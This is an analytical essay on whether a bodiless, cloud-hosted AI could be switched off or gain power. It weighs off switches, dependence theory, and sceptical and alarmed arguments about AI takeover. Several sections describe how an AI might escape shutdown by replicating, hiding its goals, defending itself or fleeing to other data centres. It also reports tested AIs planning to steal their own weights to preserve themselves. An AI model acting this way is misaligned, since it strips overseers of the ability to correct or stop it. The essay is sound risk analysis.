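# Whether dependence on physical infrastructure limits how much power an AI without a body could gain

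## What a cloud-hosted AI depends on, and who can switch it off

A disembodied AI runs on computers and has no robots or other machinery of its own. Examples include the chatbots and software agents that companies rent out over the internet. They run in data centres, which are buildings of networked computers with their own power supply and cooling. People own and guard these buildings and pay for their electricity. Some writers conclude that such an AI would always stay weak because somebody could turn it off. Others think a capable enough AI could spread, or make people depend on it, until nobody could turn it off.

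The disagreement over whether people could control a powerful AI by switching it off predates cloud computing. In a May 1951 BBC radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, the mathematician Alan Turing supposed that machines might one day think better than people do. He said people might still keep them subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments". IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* presents the remark as a joke with some common sense in it. The remark is less reassuring in context, because Turing said that even if this worked, the species would feel greatly humbled. In another talk around the same time, he said that machines should be expected "to take control" at some stage. The first remark allows that people might stay in control, while the second expects them to lose it, and most later arguments fall somewhere between the two.

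The roboticist Rodney Brooks recounts in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence* that Turing's 1948 paper, *Intelligent Machinery*, considered a robot with cameras, microphones and wheels, controlled remotely by a very large computer. Turing thought this was probably the "sure" way to build a thinking machine, but rejected it as too slow and impractical. He proposed instead to see what could be done with a brain "more or less without a body", starting with games, language learning, translation, cryptography and mathematics. A machine can do all of these without a body because they only involve taking in and producing symbols, but it still depends on people to supply its electricity.

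### From a phone to a chip and back

When someone types a question into a chatbot on a phone, the phone does almost none of the work. It sends the text over a mobile or home network to the edge of the AI company's own network. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the rest of the path for Google's Gemini assistant. Equipment inside the data centre routes the prompt to an "AI computer", a tray holding an ordinary processor and memory, connected to one or more trays of accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the arithmetic. The company has already put the model's weights there, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Other models score, rank and classify along the way. Ostrovsky (2026) estimates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that one answer takes roughly 100 trillion calculations.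 The text then travels back to the phone.

Elsworth and colleagues measured 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt, less energy than nine seconds of television. A prompt uses so little only because the rest of the building is already running. The accelerators accounted for 58% of the energy, and the remainder went to the processors and memory beside them, idle machines kept in reserve, cooling and power conversion. Ostrovsky puts the chips' share lower, at under half of an AI data centre's power. The two figures need not conflict, because Google counted only its own machines answering prompts, in a fleet where cooling and power conversion add about a tenth to the energy used for computing.

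Cooling's share of a data centre's energy use is a poor measure of how much the chips depend on it. Tightly packed chips produce intense heat, which modern data centres remove by pumping liquid through metal plates pressed against the hardware. If the pumps stop, the chips must slow down and then shut down, probably within minutes.

A cloud-hosted AI's dependencies differ in how quickly a failure takes effect. Chips stop as soon as they lose power, so data centres keep batteries and generators. A loss of cooling is the next fastest to take effect. If the network link breaks, the model keeps running but cannot affect anything outside its building, so for most purposes it might as well be off. Losing the weights matters only if nobody has another copy. A lack of spare parts, or of staff to fit them, takes the longest to have an effect.

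Google keeps idle machines to absorb surges in traffic and to take over when other machines fail. The service is designed to lose hardware without users noticing, and the same design protects it against someone who tries to shut it down by unplugging one machine.

The largest AI data centers can draw about as much power as a large city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first as of November 2026, with a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates capacity, not actual draw, from satellite images and permits. It estimates that about 80% of such figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the real number could easily be 750 or 1,400 megawatts. The figure also excludes cooling.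 Adding about a fifth, the group's default allowance for Amazon's sites, would bring the whole facility to just over 1,200 megawatts.

A data-centre campus draws too much electricity to hide or to supply without planning, which is the sceptics' best physical evidence that infrastructure would limit an AI's power. But this applies to the whole campus, and a single copy of a model needs far less hardware.

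### Six off switches

An off switch here is any way people can stop a system. A cloud-hosted AI has at least six, which differ in how far they reach, who holds them and what else they shut down. The speeds below are order-of-magnitude estimates, inferred from how such equipment normally works.

| Off switch | Who holds it | How fast it works | What else it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the process (the running program) | Engineers at the company that runs the model | Seconds for one copy, longer for thousands | Little beyond the task in hand |
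| Close the account | The model company or the cloud provider | Minutes | Everything else the customer runs on that account |
| Power down the server | The data centre's operator | Seconds to minutes | Other jobs on the same machine |
| Shut the building | The site's owner or operator | Minutes to hours | The work of every other user of the site |
| Cut the grid connection | The electricity utility or grid operator, perhaps on a government's order | Seconds at the breaker, then hours or days until backup power runs out | The whole site, and possibly the stability of the local grid |
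| Cut the national network | A government, acting through telecoms companies | Hours, where law and equipment allow it | Payments, calls, hospitals, ordinary business |

Switches further down the table require less knowledge of the AI system but cause more damage. An engineer can end one process with almost no disruption, but she has to know which process it is. A minister who cuts off a country needs to know hardly anything about the system, but would do enormous damage to everything else. This last switch isolates the computers inside the country without stopping them, and computers abroad keep running and stay connected to everyone else.

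The first two switches are also software. To end a process or close an account, the operator types a command and relies on other programs to carry it out. In a service with spare capacity, powering down one server mostly moves its work to another, so an operator who wants to stop the service has to change the instructions that determine what the fleet runs.

The organisation that runs an AI often doesn't own the data centre it runs in. Epoch AI lists the data centre Colossus 1 as the property of SpaceXAI and names Anthropic, a rival AI developer, as its user. Under such an arrangement, only the user can end the AI's processes directly, and only the owner can shut down the building. A large site may also serve many users, so shutting it down to stop one AI would cut off the others too. One building also holds only a small share of the world's AI computing capacity. The 86 sites in Epoch AI's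 *AI data centers* together hold an estimated 44% of it.

Utilities may be losing the ability to cut power to some data centers. Ostrovsky reports that AI companies have had to wait for grid connections and have turned to generating power on site, usually by burning natural gas. *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (Uptime Intelligence, 2026) reports that the largest campuses proposed in 2025 would build and run their own off-grid supply. Many of these may never be built. If they are, only the campus operator and its gas supplier would be able to cut the power, not the local utility. People could still shut the campus down, but fewer of them, and they would be the people with the most to lose by doing so.

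Turing's idea of turning off the power at strategic moments has a modern counterpart in managing demand on the electricity grid. If American data centres cut their yearly energy use by 0.25%, by partly shutting down when demand peaks, the grid could recover 76 gigawatts of spare capacity. Ostrovsky adds that if this were easy, data centres would already be doing it, and that proposals for solving the technical problems are at an early stage. So even a brief, partial power-down, with a cooperative operator and no resistance, takes engineering that the industry mostly has not done.

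None of the six switches erases the model's weights. They remain stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can start the model again. Switching a model off is therefore much less final than killing, and also much less serious, which ought to make people more willing to do it.

### Stoppable, stopped and weak

People who argue about switching off an AI tend to shift between three claims: that humans *can* stop the system, that they *will* stop it, and that the system is weak.

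The first claim is about equipment, and the table above largely settles it for an AI whose operator knows where it is running. The second is about people. Someone has to notice a reason to switch the system off, have the authority to do it, and accept the losses in the table's right-hand column. The third is about what the system can get done while it is on, including what it can get people to do for it.

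Whether a system can be switched off, whether anyone would switch it off, and how much power it has are separate questions. A large bank could switch off its payment system this afternoon, but it won't, and nobody would call the system unimportant because it can be switched off. Nobody will ever bother to stop a forgotten web page on a neglected server, yet the page has no influence. A computer worm can circulate for years after its author has lost interest, beyond anyone's power to remove completely, and still achieve almost nothing. So an off switch alone doesn't show that an AI is weak. Someone must also be willing to use it, or at least able to make a believable threat to do so. Turing's phrase assumes this, since someone has to recognise a strategic moment when it arrives. The sceptics' full case doesn't rest only on the existence of an off switch, but it is common to infer weakness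 from that alone.

### Power as the other side's dependence

"Weak" and "powerful" need to be defined before anyone can argue about them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described advanced AI as "a country of geniuses in a data center", and the blog post *All Watched Over* (2026) asks whether the ruler of that country is the company that owns the data centre or the AI itself. The sociologist Richard Emerson would have objected to the form of the question. He argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) that saying someone has power is empty until one adds over whom, because power belongs to the relation between two parties and not to either one.

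He defined the power of A over B as the amount of resistance on B's part that A could potentially overcome. It exists whether or not A ever uses it. Its source is B's dependence:

power of A over B = dependence of B on A

The same equation holds with A and B swapped, so each relation has two equations. B's dependence on A rises with B's investment in goals that A can help or hinder, and falls as B finds other ways to reach them, allowing for the drawbacks of those alternatives. Emerson specified only the direction of these effects and left the exact formula to be determined by experiment. For example, a home builder's dependence on a lender rises with how much he wants the house and falls with the number of other lenders in town.

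Emerson had people and groups in mind, from playmates to nations. The application to AI that follows is not his.

A cloud-hosted AI depends almost completely on electricity because it can't run without it, whether or not it wants anything in the sense that a person does. It could use other data centres and other generators, but people run those too, so its dependence on people *in general* is about as high as dependence gets. It may depend much less on any one company if others hold the same weights and would be willing to run it.

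People also depend on an AI, more so when they badly want what it supplies and less so when they could get it from a rival model, older software, or a clerk who remembers how the job used to work. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, by Ostrovsky's count, but a user who can move to a competitor in five minutes does not depend on it much. Dependence is much greater at a hospital that has rebuilt its admissions around one system and let the old procedure lapse.

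Emerson illustrated his theory with invented scores from 1 to 5, and the same method works here. Suppose a firm runs an AI on its own servers to draft letters. The AI's dependence on the firm is 5 and the firm's dependence on the AI is 1, so the firm has a power advantage of 4. Some years later, payroll, stock control and customer service all run through the AI, and the staff who did that work have left. The firm can still switch the AI off as quickly as before, but its dependence on the AI is now 4, so its advantage has shrunk to 1.

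By then the two sides depend on each other, and either can hurt the other by withholding what it supplies. According to Emerson, each party may still exert a great deal of control over the other even when their dependence is equal. The AI case differs from his examples of playmates and lenders, in which each person can withhold something separately. An operator who cuts off an AI's electricity also cuts off its services to customers, so people lose what they had come to rely on even if the AI makes no threat or is incapable of making one.

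The ability to switch off an AI also gives people less influence over its behaviour than it seems to. Cutting the power stops any system, but the prospect of a cut influences only systems that respond to it. Turing's hope of keeping machines subservient is a hope for this kind of influence.

Emerson found that an unequal relation can move towards balance in exactly four ways. If the AI is the weaker party, it could come to need less of what people supply, as it does when better chips and software cut the electricity required for a given level of ability. It could gain other sources of supply. People could come to want its services more. Or people could lose their alternatives to it, as in Emerson's example of organised labour, where workers who act together leave the employer nobody else to hire. People can make the same four moves when they are the weaker party. A firm that keeps a second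 supplier and a few trained clerks, for example, is maintaining other sources of supply. These changes can happen without anyone planning them. In Emerson's story of three children, one makes a new friend and slowly comes to dominate the old one, without any of them necessarily understanding what is happening.

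## The case that an AI without a body would be weak

The best-known version of this case is a joke by Barack Obama. In October 2016, President Obama talked about AI with Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, in an interview for Wired. Ito said that a general AI would take a dozen or two breakthroughs, so people could watch for them. Obama answered that "you just have to have somebody close to the power cord", and that when people saw it coming, "you gotta yank that electricity out of the wall, man".

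The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, reprinted the exchange. Earlier in the interview, Obama said he had advised his national security team to worry less for now about machines taking over and more about hostile people breaking into computer systems. His remark about the power cord was an aside, but it depends on the AI having a cord and on someone friendly standing near it, seeing the danger coming, and pulling it.

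People who think a disembodied AI would be weak tend to treat three separate arguments as one. The off-switch argument, which Obama made, is that people could stop the AI. The hands argument is that the AI couldn't do physical work, even to repair its own machines. The head-start argument is that states, companies and rich people already hold the land, money and weapons, and would resist a newcomer. Refuting one of these arguments doesn't refute the others, because an AI that nobody could switch off might still be unable to do physical work, and an AI with a million robots might still face an army.

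### The off switch in six premises

Written out in full, the off-switch argument needs six premises:

1. The AI runs on physical machines.
2. People control those machines.
3. People would notice the danger in time.
4. They would be willing to act.
5. No working copy of the AI lies beyond their reach.
6. The AI cannot replace the human work that keeps its machines running.

If all six premises hold, the AI would stay weak, in the sense that it could not keep any power that people wanted to take back. It could still have plenty of influence that nobody minded. Obama's remark covers the first four premises but not the other two, because an appliance with one cord has no copy elsewhere and doesn't repair itself.

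Premise 1 is true of all software. Any of the other premises could be false, and if one is, it no longer follows that an AI without a body would be feeble, though a weaker conclusion usually still follows.

The owner of a data center campus with its own gas turbines might refuse to shut down an AI that was making him rich. Other people could still stop the AI, but only by force, which could mean sending the police or, at worst, a missile. That would require a government that had the necessary force and was prepared to use it.

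If nobody notices the danger, nobody will use an off switch, even if it works. The AI is then limited to what it can do unobserved. This seriously limits its ability to build factories, but limits its ability to gradually gain influence over people's decisions much less.

People may also notice the danger and tolerate it. A firm that has come to rely on an AI for its payroll can still shut the system down, but would lose money by doing so. A sensible manager leaves the AI on while its behaviour costs the firm less than a shutdown would, and turns it off once it costs more. The AI therefore has some power over the firm, but only as much as the cost of a shutdown allows.

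If people can't reach every copy of an AI, they can't eliminate it, but a surviving copy doesn't make the AI strong, because one copy can do only one copy's work. A system doing the work of millions would need a site too large to hide.

Unlike the other premises, premise 6 rules out a gradual change in which an AI builds and repairs its own machines until premise 2 is no longer true. Even if an AI could do all its own maintenance, somebody could still cut its power before that change was complete. Premise 6 also gives the sceptics an argument if the other premises fail, because an AI that nobody could switch off would still need technicians, who could go on strike.

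AI Impacts, a research group, uses the same dependence to argue against scenarios in which an AI kills everyone. Much of what grid engineers and chip makers know is unwritten and learned from colleagues on the job, and other organisations have found it hard to copy. An AI that killed these people would destroy the system that sustains it. It might learn to do their work, but unless it first tested that it could do all of it, it would be risking its future on untried skills. This gives an AI a good reason to keep people alive, but it doesn't imply that the AI would be weak, since kings depended on farmers and still ruled them.

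The premises also have to hold every time. If people caught and stopped 99% of dangerous systems, and the cases were independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred such systems got through would be about 63%. A sceptic can accept that figure without much alarm, as long as any system that gets through has no money and no way to act physically.

### An AI with no hands

Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist, has argued for years that physical constraints would limit an AI's power. In a 2023 essay for his newsletter, Understanding AI, he wrote that nobody can control the world without manpower, infrastructure and natural resources. He argued that a rogue AI, one that pursues ends its operators did not authorise and that they no longer control, would start with none of these. He added that few if any robots were agile enough to fix overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace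 failing servers.

Lee's favourite example is the 2015 attack in which Russian hackers shut down part of Ukraine's electricity grid. In a 2023 interview with Faster, Please!, *Why all your biggest fears about AI ... might be wrong*, he said the engineers bypassed the computers and turned the power back on within a few hours. He said there were very few cases of hackers causing large physical damage. The Ukrainian case supports him, but the quick recovery depended on engineers who were on site and could still run the grid without the software. A utility whose engineers had lost those skills would probably have had a much longer blackout. Lee also allowed for exceptions, such as nuclear missiles connected to the internet or a laboratory that made a deadly virus to order. He proposed guarding the missiles and regulating the laboratories.

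The usual reply is that a far more intelligent system would find a way round these limits. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, objected to this kind of reply in the Journal of Cyber Policy in December 2025, arguing that the supposed threat rests on an assumed "omnipotence". His objection is fair against anyone who assumes that intelligence automatically brings power. On Emerson's account, power consists of other people's dependence, and nobody depends on a brilliant machine in a sealed room. The objection is much weaker against someone who explains, step by step, how the machine would turn intelligence into power, because the critic then has to show which step fails.

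Lee's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* (Understanding AI, 2025) reviews the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He divides their case into three claims: people are on the way to building AI with superhuman intelligence, such systems will gain a lot of power over the physical world, and nobody knows how to make sure they use it well. Lee expects fast enough progress to take the first claim seriously, and he agrees that designers can't make AI models predictably follow human instructions. He thinks the claim about power is the weakest of the three.

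Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligent AI would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA", after which it could design living things to suit its needs. They describe trees as factories that copy themselves and turn air into wood, and they expect that an AI with a good enough understanding of biochemistry would build such factories for its own purposes. Lee responds by citing their argument, elsewhere in the same book, that AI companies grow their models rather than craft them, and that nobody, however clever, can predict the results of such a process, or those of evolution. Lee agrees and thinks the same is true of an AI trying to predict a living cell, a war or an election, so at some point somebody has to run experiments in the real world, which are slow and often go wrong.

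In a discussion with readers under another Understanding AI essay, Lee granted that a million AIs, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could design a rocket much sooner than a human team, but somebody would still have to build and test it. A reader answered that tests are only a shortcut for people who lack the computing power to simulate everything. Lee replied that every workable simulation simplifies, and that only a physical test shows whether it has simplified in the right places. A supplier might also send a part that doesn't match its specification. The reader then pointed out that builders get a new skyscraper design right the first time, without putting up prototypes. An AI that meant harm could also do some testing, as long as it needed few enough tests, and did them fast enough, to stay ahead of people.

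Builders get skyscrapers right because they have a long record of earlier buildings, materials tests and collapses to learn from, and an AI could use the same record. The record is thinnest for things nobody has made before, such as a new kind of organism, and an AI would need such things to overwhelm everyone by surprise. So the need for experiments probably slows an AI more in the scenarios that frighten people most than in ordinary engineering.

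This part of the case doesn't depend on doubting that machine learning could produce minds as fully intelligent as human ones. Constantin gives up that doubt in *Rethinking AI* but still holds that mastering the physical world requires interacting with it. That interaction needn't involve a body, however, because an AI that people consult about their experiments learns the results when they report back.

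Forecasts of how long an AI would need human workers differ widely. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Lee debated the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra about self-sufficient AI, meaning AI that could keep its hardware, power and supply chain going without human labour. Cotra thought it more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. He based his estimate on years of writing about self-driving cars and sidewalk robots, which always took longer than people expected. Even on his numbers, the hands argument would probably stop applying eventually.

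### Starting from nothing

Lee thinks people have drawn the wrong lesson from chess about what intelligence can do. Both players see the whole board, the rules are simple, and each side starts with the same pieces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. Outside chess, some players start with nearly all the resources, and a rogue AI would begin with what Lee calls a "massive material disadvantage" against governments, large corporations and other institutions that don't want to give up their power.

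In the discussion under his 2023 essay, Lee considered a suggestion by Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, that AIs might "develop enough military technology and equipment to overpower civilization". Lee imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the mental labour of a million workers. It would need a permit for a large factory, and the local authorities would want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory was for. The people it hired would work out that they were making killer robots, and some would report it. If it built on a deserted Pacific island, it would need ports and airports first, and the American government would probably notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops around the world could produce small arms, but not the heavy equipment needed for a global war. A reader of the 2025 review raised a similar problem about energy, asking whether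 a superintelligence would have to spend a decade fighting the planning system for an extra 100 gigawatts, as human developers of data centres do.

Lee's example is a convincing argument against the idea that an AI could raise a private army from scratch, though he admitted that a superintelligence might think of something he couldn't. The AI might also not need to hide, because a company with a human chief executive could openly build a robot factory for customers who wanted robots, and officials would have no reason to refuse the permit.

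History gives the head-start argument mixed support. In the sixteenth century Portugal, a small and fairly poor kingdom, used somewhat better ships and cannon to force concessions from much larger and richer states around the Indian Ocean. But the Portuguese brought their cannon with them. A reply under Lee's 2023 essay, apparently his own, makes this point about the European conquest of North America, where settlers who landed without modern tools or weapons would have needed decades to make a gun. An AI might know how to make one on its first day and still, like those settlers, lack the tools to do it.

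The head start also matters less the faster a newcomer grows. Suppose an AI controls a millionth of what its opponents control. If its holdings double relative to theirs every year, it catches up in about 20 years, and if they double every month, it catches up in about 20 months. An unequal start therefore gives opponents time, which helps them little unless somebody uses it to act. How much time they have depends on how fast the AI could turn what it has into more. Experiments, construction and hired labour all slow that growth, so the head-start argument relies on the hands argument more than it seems to.

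An AI is also supposed to lack people's trust at the start. In a reply under the essay where Lee discussed rockets, a commenter who again appears to be Lee argues that people are easiest to persuade face to face and by someone they feel connected to, while an AI has no friends and can't meet anybody. That may be true of a program that has just escaped from a laboratory, but not of a popular chatbot, whose users already ask it for advice.

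### The wartime scientists

Lee uses the Second World War as evidence that intelligence alone doesn't bring power. The physicists of the Manhattan Project helped the United States build the first nuclear weapons, and the mathematicians at Bletchley Park broke coded German messages. Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Alan Turing were presumably better at physics and mathematics than Franklin Roosevelt, Winston Churchill and Harry Truman, but none of the scientists gained significant political power. Their discoveries strengthened existing leaders, because only a government could mobilise the resources to enrich the uranium and intercept the messages.

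The example shows that a brilliant adviser doesn't automatically take over from the person he advises, but it has three weaknesses as a guide to AI. First, there were few great scientists, and they needed sleep. Second, they wanted much the same thing as their leaders, which was to beat Germany, so the war hardly tested what happens when the adviser wants something else. Third, they couldn't copy themselves. If Turing could have filled every desk at Bletchley Park and then the War Office with another Turing, Churchill would have received all his intelligence from one man, with nobody else to check it with and, in Emerson's terms, no alternative source of supply.

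A sceptic can reasonably reply that the scientists who made the atomic bomb possible sometimes had different aims from their leaders. In July 1945 Leo Szilard organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first seen public surrender terms and refused them. The United States government still got its way without any trouble, and dropped two bombs the next month.

Each copy of an AI needs chips and electricity, which somebody has to pay for and could stop paying for, just as a thousand extra Enrico Fermis would still have needed the government's uranium. People can also copy an AI and have the copies check each other, which Churchill couldn't have done with Alan Turing.

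The replies are most convincing for an AI that, like the physicists, needs something scarce and physical from the people it works for. They are less convincing for an AI that does most of a government's analysis and drafting. Szilard could not block the decision he disliked. He wasn't writing the president's briefings or running the air force's supply system, and the government could have replaced him.

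### Rival AIs as a defence

Lee's last argument is that people could use another AI against a rogue one. Similarly, someone playing chess against a computer can run a second copy of the program and play the moves it recommends, which gives about an even chance of winning. Lee expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly more intelligent than the smartest humans, and rival companies to catch up within months. So the AI would have to outwit people advised by the second-best AI, which is much harder than outwitting people on their own.

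In Emerson's terms, the rival AI is a second supplier, but the advisers have to be on the human side. Lee thinks people will probably still be able to give copies of leading models different goals, through instructions or further training, so some copies would help with the defence. But he has also agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares that nobody can design models to follow instructions predictably, and that would apply to the defenders' AIs as well as the rogue one. Lee could answer that the defenders only need advisers that don't all fail in the same way at the same time. Models from different companies might meet that standard, but copies of a single model are less likely to, because they share whatever fault made the first one go wrong.

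Running more AIs to be safe from one of them also makes people more dependent on AI. Lee seems aware of this. A reply under his 2023 essay, which again reads as his, calls it totally plausible that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. His remedy is not to give AI control of weapons and other key infrastructure, though he isn't sure people will have the foresight and discipline to do this. So his conclusion is that an AI without a body would start out weak, and would stay weak as long as the people who hold the land, money and weapons don't hand over control of them.

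## The case that a networked AI could not be shut down

Officials at the British Foreign Office once asked Oliver Sourbut, who writes about the risks of AI, "If it gets too dangerous, can we just unplug it?" *Can't we just unplug it?* sets out the substance of his answer. Sourbut notes that a system can often do its task better by preventing its operator from shutting it down, which gives it a reason to resist. But he treats this separately from what makes a system hard to shut down in practice, and many of his examples, such as weeds, wildfires and flash floods, have no motives.

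Sourbut lists six properties that make a system harder to unplug: redundancy, other people's dependence on it, rapid gains in power, imperceptibility, defence and replication. Each comes in degrees, and he thinks a high enough degree of any one could prevent shutdown. Developers already have commercial reasons to build AI systems that are redundant, that people depend on and that gain power quickly. He thinks imperceptibility, defence and replication are more likely to come from the AI itself, once it understands its situation well enough to see their use.

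### Properties that developers have reasons to build

Software engineers consider a single point of failure, one part whose loss stops everything, a severe flaw in a design. They build in spare capacity, as Google does, and plan for someone cutting the power to some of their machines. An ant colony is similarly resilient, since killing a few ants barely affects it. Anyone who wants to stop a redundant system has to find and disable every part, and Sourbut says it is unclear how to mitigate this.

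Redundancy is a much bigger obstacle for outsiders trying to shut down a networked AI than for its operator. The operator can stop the whole service with a few commands, as long as the software that controls the machines still works and nobody else has a copy of the weights. Engineers also don't always achieve redundancy. A commentary in UnHerd described an outage at Cloudflare, a company that handles web traffic for other sites, which took down ChatGPT, X and Spotify at the same time.

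When people call a large bank too big to fail, they mean that other things they value depend on it. Closing the bank would damage those things, which makes closing it less attractive. Sourbut thinks it may matter more that anyone who values one of those things has a reason to oppose the closure. He therefore asks who the "we" is in "can we just unplug it?" People have struggled to agree on cutting fossil fuels even though the harm is fairly clear, and he expects agreement to be harder when the danger is more ambiguous, as it is with AI.

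Sourbut expects dependence to be the first of the six properties to make a practical difference. He thinks emotional dependence and concern for AI welfare could create as much pressure against unplugging AI systems as economic dependence does. He considers the welfare concern misplaced for present systems, though he admits that nobody knows, and he sees large risks in letting people treat AIs as pets, friends or partners. In *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) argue for unplugging a hypothetical AI that perfectly mimics human emotion and begs to stay on. But a government that wanted to shut down a popular AI companion would have to deal with the users who disagreed, whether or not they were right.

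Rapid gains in power are a problem because people may have the access and equipment to stop something but not the time, as with a flash flood. A pandemic moves more slowly, but the institutions that respond to it are also slow. The usual worry about AI is that a system might help build a better one, which would help build a still better one, with each step taking less time. Developers competing for customers have reasons to encourage this. Sourbut sees no real remedy except to anticipate rapid gains and build cautiously, and he thinks faster ways to shut down servers and data centres would help only a little.

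A quick off switch helps only a little because the switch is rarely the slowest part of a shutdown. An engineer can end a process in seconds, but if stopping the AI would close half a country's payment system, the engineer will ask a manager, who will ask a minister, who may want a week to take advice. Whether the shutdown comes in time depends on how fast the AI gains power and how long the slowest of these people takes to agree. The more people depend on an AI, the more of them will expect a say in stopping it, which gives it more time to gain power.

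### Properties an AI might develop for itself

Imperceptibility can mean that people don't notice a system gaining power, or that they know about its power but don't notice that it is heading somewhere harmful. Sourbut's example of a coup involving treachery fits the second case, because everyone knows that the army has tanks but the government trusts the general who is about to use them.

To hide its goals deliberately, an AI would have to understand what its operators were looking for, but its goals could also go unnoticed without any deceit. Sourbut points out that nobody understands a model's weights well enough to find a goal or an intention in them. He adds that testing a system only by watching what it does can't, in general, guarantee what it will do next. Developers who sell a system they don't understand are therefore already selling one whose goals are to some degree undetectable.

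Defence means that a system, or somebody acting for it, responds to attempts to shut it down or deters people from trying. Sourbut counts weapons, hacking, propaganda and legal protection as defences. An official who tries to close a large company, for example, can expect lawsuits and a publicity campaign. A large company could already use the same defences for any AI it wants to keep running. But to use weapons, an AI would have to break into the systems that control them or influence the people in charge, unless a government had already given it control.

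Sourbut singles out replication because it tends to produce the other properties. An invasive weed is hard to remove because the remaining plants can replace any that a gardener pulls up. Growth by copying is also easy to miss at first. If the number of copies of a program doubled every week, one copy would become about a thousand in ten weeks and about a million in twenty. Someone who first noticed the program at a thousand copies would already have lost half of that time.

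People already copy software for their own purposes, so an AI may spread widely before it does anything to spread itself. Sourbut says the main way to stop something that replicates is to remove or protect the resources it uses. Otherwise people have to wait until it uses up those resources, or learn to live with it, as they do with established weeds. Computer viruses spread because almost any computer can run one. A large AI model needs expensive chips for every copy, so its spread should run into limits sooner, although smaller and more efficient models would raise those limits.

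### Switching off a product that earns money

Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book Lee reviewed, answer the question in *Can we just pull the plug?*, an online supplement to the book. They first argue that the companies running AIs in their data centres don't like to turn off something that brings in revenue.

People who make this case point to how AI companies had responded to warning signs by 2025. Companies had fairly regularly seen their AIs planning to steal their own weights, and had found a reason to dismiss each incident, either that the AI was too incompetent to have succeeded or that the test was too contrived to count. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) likewise reports that AI systems under test had acted to preserve themselves but weren't yet capable enough to succeed.

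Each dismissal may have been reasonable, since a hopeless escape plan is not an emergency and an artificial test can provoke behaviour that would never occur in ordinary use. But a company that dismisses every attempt because it was incompetent will not take one seriously until an AI makes a competent attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that models haven't escaped only because they aren't yet good enough, which seems right if the companies behave as they describe. The conclusion would be weaker if companies started to treat failed attempts as a reason to stop.

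Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI more intelligent than people would have a strong incentive to conceal its plans until it had somewhere else to run, such as a data centre in a state willing to shelter it, or stolen computers running smaller, more efficient copies. By the time the operators noticed, switching off the original would achieve little. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the AI would know its own weaknesses better than its operators did, and would plan for them.

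A sceptic might reply that abilities improve gradually, so clumsy attempts should come before skilful ones and give people a warning. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the warnings have already come and the companies kept their models running. This part of the disagreement is therefore more about whether companies and governments would act on a clumsy attempt than about how clever an AI could become.

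### Bitcoin, illegal websites and stop buttons

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) argue in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that people might refuse to give up an AI. They compare AI with illegal websites, which nobody has managed to shut down permanently, and with Bitcoin, a digital currency that runs on computers belonging to many different people. They point out that many people are invested in keeping Bitcoin going, rather than focusing on its lack of a central computer that a government could seize. They expect a popular AI to attract a similar group of users, or even fans, who would resist attempts to restrict it.

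Bitcoin's design prevents any single owner from shutting it down, but it keeps running only because the people who operate its computers want it to. Together, they could end it tomorrow by turning off their machines. A widely copied AI could be in much the same position, with thousands of owners who could each stop one copy but not the others.

The comparison is better evidence that a banned AI could survive than that it could stay powerful. Illegal websites survive, but their owners have to keep moving and hiding, which limits how many ordinary customers they can reach. A banned AI might likewise persist on scattered machines while hospitals, banks and most companies stopped using it. It would then lose most of the users whose dependence had made it powerful. Bitcoin is a stronger example because people in many countries can own and trade it openly. An AI that was legal in some countries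 and banned in others would also be in a stronger position than one in hiding.

Hendrycks and colleagues also describe how people might gradually come to depend on AIs. These systems might run energy grids, or hold a great deal of practical knowledge that nobody had written down. Once people no longer had the skills to take back this work, shutting the AIs down could go from disruptive to practically impossible.

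They add that the law could become an obstacle. Some people may argue that AIs deserve rights, and some countries may grant them, so that switching one off could come to look like murder. Their examples are Sophia, a robot to which Saudi Arabia granted citizenship, and Paro, a robot that Japan entered in a household registry. Neither example is strong evidence, because honouring a single robot is very different from outlawing the shutdown of a commercial service. A law that protected AIs in general would be more serious, since an operator would need a court's approval to switch one off.

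In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, three law professors in Hong Kong make an argument about what governments owe their citizens (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025). As part of it, they call the belief that people can just unplug an AI "deeply naïve". They argue that a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than any human, might disable its own off switch or hide its existence. It might also spread copies of itself across the internet, leaving "no central switch to flip". If it were part of the power grid, communications and the financial system, removing it might do enormous damage.

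They then concede that none of this may happen, and that people may succeed in disabling a runaway superintelligence. This doesn't weaken their argument, because it relies on the precautionary principle, which says that states should act against a possible grave harm without waiting for scientific certainty. They argue that states already have a duty under international law to reduce the risk, and for this they only need to show that a shutdown might fail, which is much easier than showing that it would.

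Lawmakers have tried to make sure that a shutdown would work. Druzin and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act, which calls for people overseeing high-risk systems to be able to halt them with a "stop" button or something similar, and a California bill, vetoed by the governor in September 2024, that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to fully shut them down. It would also have required developers to consider that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. So its drafters expected that turning off some AIs would be disruptive even when the button worked, and requiring a button does not reduce that disruption.

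### How dependent rulers stay in power

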